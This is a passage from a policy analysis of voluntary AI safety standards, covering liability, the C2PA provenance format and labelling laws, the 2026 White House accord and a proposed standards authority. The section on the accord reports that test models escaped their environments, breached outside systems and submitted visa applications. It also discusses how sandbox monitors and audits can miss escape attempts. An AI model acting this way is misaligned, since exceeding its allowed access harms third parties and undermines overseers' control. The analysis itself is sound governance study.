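| Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 (2026 bills) | "Industry best practices" for developers | Protection from product liability suits |
| Washington HB 2157 (bill) | NIST or ISO 42001 | A presumption that the company complied with the bill |
| New York S 1169 (bill) | NIST or a standard that the Attorney General names | A duty for developers and deployers |

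Colorado's original text is a poor guide to future law because a state working group's proposed revision removes the references to outside standards.

These laws are weak evidence that coalition standards become law. NIST is a government agency, and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes from an international standards body. AI companies comment on drafts and send experts to committees, but they don't control what either body publishes the way the Frontier Model Forum's members control its guidance.

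The wording leaves some room for coalition standards. In Texas, a company could claim that the Forum's guidance is a "recognised" framework, though no body is assigned to decide this. The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills leave more room, because a developer would qualify by testing its systems "consistent with industry best practices". If frontier developers wrote those practices themselves, they could partly set the conditions for their own protection from lawsuits. New York's bill avoids this problem by letting a public official choose which standards qualify.

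Cybersecurity law has a precedent for a safe harbour that includes a coalition standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a listed framework, and the list includes the payment card standard.

### Contracts, procurement and insurance

Microsoft asks for ISO 42001 certification from certain suppliers that provide AI systems for sensitive uses. To enforce a contract term like this, a customer has to prove that the contract included the standard, that the supplier didn't meet it, and usually that this caused a loss. People outside the contract generally can't enforce it, so someone harmed by the AI system would need another basis for suing.

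Governments have more power as customers. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, if the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. Those requirements included a NIST publication that does not by itself bind private companies. A former employee who reported the problem received about $1.5 million of the settlement.

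The same mechanism could be powerful for AI safety, because a developer's employees can see whether it follows its framework when outsiders can't. But federal buyers have so far made little use of it for severe risks. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, which the Seoul pledge does not address.

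Insurers can ask about a company's practices before they agree to cover it. In most US states, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the applicant misstated something material to the risk. Travelers sued to do this in 2022 after International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, said on a form that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy within weeks, so its answer had made an optional security practice a condition of its cover.

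The AI insurance market is still small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and combines it with audits and insurance. INPO's members have a similar arrangement, but this standard was written by a private company rather than a coalition of developers. Many ordinary insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the insurance data firm Verisk introduced standard clauses for excluding generative AI harm from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask about a company's safety framework.

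### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company's lawyers have an obvious reason to delete specific promises if those promises lead to lawsuits. The puffery rule adds to that incentive, because a boast about a safety mission carries less legal risk than a description of how the company monitors its sandboxes. Publishing less also gives opponents less evidence. LASST built much of its complaint on OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR, both released on 26 August, less than five weeks before it sued.

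There is little evidence that companies weaken their safety promises because of liability. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, quoted by Duball, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which shows that its lawyers have considered the risk, but not that the company weakened a promise in response. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public or redacted material, but companies under investigation often do that.

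The timing also doesn't show whether fear of liability led companies to loosen their frameworks. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of theirs in 2025, before the lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach. Fear of future lawsuits could have contributed, but competition explains the changes at least as well. Anthropic did not list liability among its reasons for dropping the commitment to pause, though a company would have little reason to disclose that motive.

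The evidence from climate policy is somewhat better. The consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. By then, critics of corporate "greenwashing" had brought a number of deception claims. The survey did not establish that companies kept quiet because they feared such claims, but it does show that they sometimes keep even favourable commitments quiet.

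Other legal rules push companies towards writing more down. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which limits how much they can hide, but they can still word it vaguely. To use the Texas defence, a company must be able to prove that it has an internal review process. In a negligence case, a developer with no written safety rules would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to keep detailed internal rules and publish a vaguer version. Safety inside the company might not suffer, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a coalition standard had changed anything.

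## Content provenance: from a shared technical standard to labelling laws

A company can't be as vague about a file format as about a safety policy, because software can either read a file or it can't. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for attaching a signed record of origin to an image, video or sound recording. These records are publicly called Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began work on the format in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The standard was purely voluntary at first, but laws in California and the European Union now require much of what it does.

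### How the record works

When someone makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the software builds the record in four steps:

1. It writes a series of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. In a clip that The Washington Post made, the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".
2. It calculates a hash of the video, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the data. The hash ties the record to that exact file.
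3. It combines hashes of all the assertions into a single "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. ImgKey, an unofficial guide to the standard, explains that this signature is what makes tampering evident.
4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature inside the video file, in a package called a manifest.

To check the record, a platform's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the signer's public key to confirm that the signature was made with the matching secret key. Finally, it looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers and uses a timestamp to confirm that the signer's credentials were valid when the record was signed.

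C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that trust depends on the signer's identity. A valid record doesn't show that a picture is truthful. If someone pointed a C2PA camera at a fake photo on a screen, the camera would still sign a valid record. A missing record is also weak evidence that a photo is fake, since most genuine photos have none.

Records are also easy to lose. A social media platform usually compresses an uploaded video into a new, smaller file, which has no record unless the platform's software copies it over. Copying the old manifest isn't enough, because its hash doesn't match the new file, so the platform also has to sign a new record that describes the change. A screenshot loses the record too, because the phone saves the pixels on the screen as a new image without reading the original file's manifest.

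If a file loses its provenance record, the standard has a backup. Software can use an invisible watermark or a "fingerprint" of the content to look up the record in an online database. Either can survive moderate changes, according to ImgKey. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested this remedy to California's legislators in April 2025, but warned that common screenshot and compression tools can remove watermarks fairly easily. People can also fake watermarks by running a real photo through a generator that returns it unchanged except for the mark.

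### Who adopted it, and why

| Company | Joined the coalition | Use of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2021, as a founder | LinkedIn, which it owns, promised labels in 2024 |
| Google | February 2024 | Attached them more consistently by March 2026 than in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Attached them to images from February 2024, and later to videos from the Sora app |
| TikTok | 2024, and its steering committee in July 2026 | Has read them since May 2024 |
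| Meta | September 2024 | Promised in February 2024 to label AI images, but apparently attached no records to its own in March 2026 |
| Amazon | September 2024 | Attaches them to images from its Titan generator |

Some of the companies' policies have large gaps. OpenAI calls the record an "industry standard signature" and promises it for all Sora videos, but The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers did not add one. Another company could build an app on Sora that produces videos with no record of origin.

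Companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge committed to marking AI-generated audio and images. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord listed C2PA's standard and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, as examples of methods companies could use.

The first big adoptions came slightly before the Munich accord was signed. OpenAI announced its plan to attach records in January 2024, Meta announced its labels on 6 February, and Google joined the coalition two days later. The signed text therefore could not have prompted these moves, though the negotiations may have prompted some of them. Worry about elections is a more plausible cause, since OpenAI announced its plan in a post about elections.

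Companies' later actions also suggest that the accord had little influence of its own. Snap and X signed it, but The Washington Post found no apparent ties between Snapchat and the standard, and X, formerly Twitter, was no longer a member of the coalition. Pinterest did not sign the accord, but announced in April 2025 that it would use the standard to label AI-generated images. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies.

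The influence of expected laws is harder to rule out. Meta and Amazon joined a month after the EU's AI Act entered into force, the same month California's governor signed the first version of the state's AI Transparency Act, and two months before a US presidential election. Stronger evidence that laws had an effect came later. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in August 2026 that some AI companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws took effect.

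The coalition's own influence is probably clearest in the choice of format. Elections and laws gave companies a reason to mark AI-generated content, but the companies could have chosen incompatible formats. Google, OpenAI, Adobe and Amazon instead attach records that the same software can read, which is hard to explain without C2PA.

### Whether viewers see a label

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded one Sora video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and the notice did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the provenance record. A single clip can't give a reliable success rate, but Indicator ran a much larger test the same month and a second one in March 2026.

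| Test | Items | Platforms | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | By one platform |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169 posts (33%), with Pinterest best at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos | The same 5 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

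In the first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that by March every platform except Instagram had improved, and that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all content from OpenAI's models. So the system can work well when one company attaches the record and another reads it.

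Many of the remaining failures began with the company that made the content. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos made with Meta AI. If the test had drawn equally on the tools of Google, Meta and OpenAI, a platform that labelled everything except Meta's content would have scored 67%, the same as LinkedIn and Pinterest. The match may be a coincidence, because the upload device also affected the results.

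Coalition membership does not reliably predict how a company behaves. Microsoft and Meta both sit on C2PA's steering committee, yet Microsoft's LinkedIn tied for first place in March and Meta's Instagram came last. Meta appears to be free-riding, though the cause may be less deliberate. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

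TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Make Influence (2026), a marketing company's page that relays TikTok's announcements. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of AI videos that TikTok missed.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This goes somewhat too far, since four of the five platforms had improved within five months, before California imposed any labelling duty on them. But they knew that such a duty would start in January 2027, so the improvement wasn't clearly voluntary.

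### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 to cover companies that make generative AI. In October 2025, AB 853 (text in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) extended the act to platforms and cameras and moved its start date to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1000 and AB 2713, which rewrote several of the act's duties.

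| Who | Since or from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September | Put a hidden record in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it |
| Large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Detect records, show users what they contain, and do not knowingly strip them |
| Sites that host AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Do not knowingly offer a model that leaves out the required records |
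| Makers of cameras and other recording devices | 1 January 2028 | Embed records by default in content from newly produced devices |

The hidden record must state the provider, the AI system and its version, the time of creation, and whether the system created or altered the content. SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), also requires the record to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". The current text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) does not require platforms to act on data that does not meet "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body".

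None of these provisions names C2PA, but the committee's analysis of AB 853 cited it as evidence that companies could build the necessary technology. This is a fairly direct route from a coalition standard to a legal duty. C2PA had anticipated something like it, noting in its specification that regulators might use the document to set standards.

California's approach is looser than Nevada's, which required businesses to follow the payment card standard by name. If a better format replaced C2PA's, California's requirements could shift to it without a new vote. But the act does not define "widely adopted" or "established standards-setting body", which leaves its requirements uncertain. The companies that must obey the law also help determine which format is widely adopted.

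The 2025 version had a related gap. Platforms only had to read records that met widely adopted specifications, but AI providers did not have to make their records interoperable with those specifications. A provider could therefore have invented a private format that no platform had to read. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes SB 1000's author warning that this could fragment the system. SB 1000 largely closes the gap.

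Industry groups cited the coalition's work as one reason to oppose AB 853. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, argued that C2PA was still developing its standards and that "rigid mandates" could undermine the work. TechNet also called SB 1000's requirement that providers offer users a visible label unfeasible. Legislators removed the requirement, and in June 2026 TechNet offered to support the bill if they amended it further. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for ordinary people to learn where content came from. As with SB 53, legislators kept the technical practice that large companies had already accepted and dropped one that the companies resisted.

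The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single breach that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a company like Google. But city attorneys and county counsels can also sue, whereas under SB 53 only the Attorney General can.

Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, examined 13 large AI providers and found that seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Indicator published these results ten days after the duty began, and some companies may since have complied by sending users to another company's tool, which SB 1000 allows.

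### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial (DLA Piper, 2026). Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though Indicator reports that all providers in the EU have until 2 December to make their content detectable.

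The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards" but does not name a specific standard. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that sets out the details, and the Commission released it in June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)).

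Signatories to the code promise to record in a file's metadata whether AI generated or altered the content, and to sign and time-stamp that information "in a secure and tamper-evident manner". IPTC notes that the code does not name C2PA, but considers C2PA the only technology that fits this description. IPTC wants companies to adopt C2PA, so it isn't neutral, though the description closely matches the four steps above.

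C2PA alone would not satisfy the whole code. Tech Policy Press explains that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements, so the code encourages providers to combine several. A watermark can survive a screenshot, though it holds less information than signed metadata, which is precise but easy to lose. The code, as quoted by CEPIC, also commits signatories not to remove existing marks when they process someone else's content, as long as the marks are "recognisable as per open standards".

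By 18 November 2026, the code's section for providers had 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Amazon and Adobe, two important members of C2PA, were not on the list. In a post by Massin (2026), Google linked its signature to its existing work on C2PA and SynthID.

Meta's signature is more surprising, because it had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models a year earlier. One plausible reason is that Meta helps steer the coalition whose format fits the marking code. Meta may also have wanted the benefit that signatories get, which is that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

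California's law seems to have influenced the European code. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, quotes the experts who led work on the code's marking rules as crediting the state's law with an "instrumental role". The sponsor is not a neutral source, but the quotation is specific. If the law did influence the code, California and the EU are not two independent examples of lawmakers turning to the coalition's work.

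From January 2027, California's rule will require platforms to show viewers the provenance record in a video that someone else made and uploaded, which Article 50 does not require.

### Easy to check, but of little use alone

Anyone can upload a marked file, download it again and see whether the record is still there. Indicator needed only one reporter, three companies' AI tools and a few weeks for its March audit, and a prosecutor could repeat the test and bring the results to court. By contrast, checks on the White House commitments and on safety frameworks often depended on how the reader interpreted an ambiguous sentence.

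California forbids platforms from "knowingly" stripping records, and only "to the extent technically feasible". A platform might still argue that its compression software removes records automatically, though this would be hard to maintain after several published audits. A test also covers only files that had a record to begin with. It can't count AI-generated images from tools that never attach one, and a deceptive user would often choose such a tool.

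The bigger difference from safety frameworks is that provenance depends more on what other companies do. If Anthropic tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and adds safeguards, those models become safer even if no other company does the same. But a provenance record that OpenAI attaches to its content is nearly useless to viewers if every platform deletes it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of AI-generated images have a provenance record attached when they are made, that platforms preserve and read 80% of those records, and that they label 80% of the images whose records they read. Viewers would see a label on only about half the images (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). If every AI provider attached a record to every image and the platforms changed nothing, the figure would rise only to 64%.

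This dependence gives coalition members a reason to press one another, and it is a strong argument for legal duties at each step. It also weakens the incentive to adopt early, because a company that does so pays for a system that does little until others join.

California's platform rule could allow the before-and-after comparison that the White House study lacked. Indicator already has two sets of results for the same five platforms from before the rule applies. If it repeated the audit in early 2027 and found that Instagram's rate had risen from 14% to 80%, the law would be the most likely explanation, especially if the increase was largest for content that had carried a record all along.

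## The 2026 White House accord and the plan for an industry standards authority

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models they were testing had reached beyond their test environments. Six companies responded by signing a new safety pledge at the White House on 29 September. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a permanent body to set standards for the industry.

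### From the Hugging Face breach to the accord

In the first half of 2026, federal policy on frontier models relied on voluntary testing. The Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump signed an order that invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

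OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. The New York Times later reported, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the breach. According to Duball's summary, the emails showed that executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

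These incidents exposed a weakness in the earlier pledges, which focus on whether a model is safe enough to release. The harm happened during the testing meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a stricter rule about release would not have prevented it.

Some people inside the companies were already asking for more than better testing. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said AI development needed to slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list the obstacles to slowing down as competition at home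 and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump.

The accord took a different direction, probably in part because of who wrote it. The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

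The accord therefore only loosely fits the definition of a brokered pledge. The government hosted the signing and had some influence on the wording, but the head of one of the companies wrote the draft. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*), and none of the accord's four commitments is to slow down or hold back a model.

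### The four layers

The document goes by two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Stan gives it as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The text takes up one page and sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

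1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
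3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model under test tries to leave its sandbox. Monitoring software in the first layer should detect and stop the attempt. The internal team would stage similar attempts to see whether the software catches them, and the outside auditor would run its own. If the software missed some, the board committee would hear about it and ask when engineers would fix the software.

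Under a system like this, someone at OpenAI might have noticed the missing safeguards before its agents reached Hugging Face. But The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff did raise concerns and executives did not act on them. The fourth layer could help if the internal team can report directly to directors. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the reports or send them to the government.

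The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Mascellino reports that the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The 2023 commitments went slightly further, because the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

### What an outside auditor would check

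Outside audits are the accord's main advance on earlier pledges. The Seoul text let companies decide whether outsiders would have any role, and California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. Meta, whose chief executive drafted the accord, had barely mentioned outside audits in its 2025 framework.

The auditor, however, assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company designs its monitoring software to catch 60% of a model's attempts to leave its sandbox. If an auditor stages 100 attempts and the software catches 61, the software is working as intended even though 39 attempts succeeded. The auditor could add that 60% is far too low, but the accord doesn't require the company to aim higher.

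Responsible Care's auditors had a similarly limited task, and their audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. AI auditors could do better if they tested how well the controls work. The word "evaluator" could cover such testing, but the accord does not specify which kind of audit the companies must buy.

The four layers closely resemble the way American public companies check their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The act also created a board to register and inspect audit firms, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required lead audit partners to rotate off a client after five years.

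The accord has the same structure but lacks these protections. It sets no qualifications for auditors and does not define independence. A developer could hire a firm that also sells it red-teaming, and could replace that firm after a harsh report. Evaluation firms are likely to comment on who should qualify, but their views deserve some caution because strict requirements would favour the few organisations that have already tested frontier models, while loose ones would let general audit firms compete for the same clients.

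Independent directors also have more independence at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked a model against his wishes could lose their seat at the next election.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports, and the White House published five deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

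| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

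(The December statement lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI. Musk runs both.)

These dates make the pledge much easier to check. By January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every deadline in the table without ever receiving a report.

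The sequence is also slightly odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably check. Those standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt different ones. The last item is only an aim.

The deadlines come from a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

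The task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. California's SB 53 might not have required the company to report such an incident, since nobody was hurt. The task force may therefore learn about incidents that the state law doesn't cover, though companies face no stated penalty for failing to report them.

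The FTC's part in the task force could matter more than the accord's wording. The agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can bring deception cases. Duball notes that on 29 September Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. Five days later he gave the FTC's chairman a leading role.

### What the signatories have changed so far

The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December, so it is too early to credit it with changes in companies' internal rules. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Altman said that "pacing" sometimes meant not training a model at all. Recent incidents and the company's legal exposure explain the halt better than the accord does.

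Documents from before the accord do provide a baseline, which Wang and colleagues lacked when they scored the 2023 commitments.

| Signatory | Relevant arrangements before the accord |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside experts review its risk reports in certain circumstances, and a trust separate from the board can request a review |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, and a board committee can reverse leaders' decisions |
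| Google | Google DeepMind's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it |
| Meta | Its 2025 framework mentioned that it might involve outside experts |
| xAI | It dropped a draft commitment to outside tests of its safeguards in 2025 |
| Nvidia | It has a framework, but without capability thresholds |

The accord's effect would be easiest to see at xAI, Meta or Nvidia. If xAI hired an auditor in December, after dropping outside tests a year earlier, the pledge would be the most likely reason. Anthropic could meet much of the commitment by broadening the work of its existing reviewers, so an outsider would have trouble telling how much had changed.

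There are other pressures at almost the same time. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first deadlines, and OpenAI faces lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach. But the Act only requires companies to describe their approach to outside evaluation, so it alone would be a poor explanation if all six companies appointed auditors within the same few weeks.

### Microsoft and Amazon stay out

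Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. The other accounts support this, since they name the same six signatories and the December deadlines cover only those six. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul pledge, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Microsoft's absence does not seem to reflect opposition to safety rules. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For example, an agent that needs a file it has no permission to open should report failure instead of looking for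 a password.

The draft is much more specific about a model's behaviour than the accord is, and Microsoft wrote it without joining the pledge. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. So by December there was little evidence of how either Microsoft's code or the accord worked in practice.

Microsoft has also asked for stricter law. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the company argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory". It would combine this with internal evaluation and with assessment by qualified third parties. The third-party assessment resembles the accord's third layer, but Microsoft wants government to set safety standards and keep authority over the requirements.

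Microsoft and Amazon, the two absent companies, provide a small comparison group. If they also appointed safety auditors by early 2027, industry-wide pressures would explain the appointments better than the accord would. If only the signatories did, the accord would look more effective, though a selection effect could still explain part of the difference.

### The dispute over self-policing

Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry and argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. That concern is reasonable for generalist inspectors, but it is hard to reconcile with a pledge to let outside auditors assess the models' controls.

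Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieved. David Sacks, a White House adviser, presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation.

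Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does very little about the race, because a signatory that spends six months improving its controls still has to compete with companies that did not sign, and with the other five signatories if their standards are lower.

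A bigger problem is that the threat of government action is weak. Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards depends on companies believing that government will act if they fail. On the day of the signing, Trump promised he would "never stifle" AI's growth. Johnson said technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. The pledge could also reduce public demand for a law, as modest voluntary programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The federal bills of December suggest that the pledge had not yet reduced demand in Congress.

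### The plan for a standards authority

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fill one of the accord's largest gaps, since its planned tasks include setting standards for certifying outside auditors. CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks began before that month's calls for a slowdown. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

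The authority cannot have resulted from the accord, because talks about it were under way weeks before the signing. It could still give the term "independent auditor" a definition, if it certified auditors and the accord's signatories hired only certified ones. But the companies that planned the authority would then have helped decide who may audit them. Rules that gave seats to outside experts, or let a public body approve the certification standard, would reduce this conflict of interest.

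Overlapping membership is another difficulty. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the accord, but Meta is not among the three companies planning the authority. Microsoft and Amazon belong only to the Forum, and xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord. The three groups could easily produce three sets of best practices. A company might then follow whichever was easiest, unless a customer, insurer or law specified one.

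The authority's power would depend on what happened when a model failed its test. If the developer could release the model anyway, the test would mainly provide information, which could still be useful, particularly if the authority published the result. The authority would have much more power if companies promised to withhold any model that failed, but they could leave the authority when keeping that promise would lose them money.

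The authority's standards might gain legal force even if no statute named the authority. SB 53 and the liability bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont all refer to industry best practices, and the authority would be in a good position to claim that its standards represent those practices.

### How FINRA differs

Most of FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, although it looks like a promising model because it is a private non-profit funded largely by the firms it oversees. Congress amended the act in 1938 to let private associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The law now requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association, and FINRA is the only general one.

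| | FINRA | The 2026 accord | An AI authority without a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all brokers who serve the public | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, for most rule changes | Nobody outside the companies | Nobody outside the authority |
| Who inspects members | FINRA and the SEC | Auditors that each company hires | The authority, if members agree |
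| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None | Whatever members accept by contract |
| Effect of leaving | The firm generally cannot do business with the public | Criticism | Criticism, and perhaps lost customers |

The last row explains most of the difference. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, so it has a strong reason to pay a fine or correct a fault. An AI developer expelled by a voluntary authority could release its next model the following day. The nuclear operators' institute has real influence although membership is not compulsory, but that influence depends on insurance and a regulator that can close plants.

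FINRA's bylaws require more public than industry members on its board, and a firm it disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not expel a firm without government review. Congress would therefore have trouble giving an AI authority the final say over a company's future.

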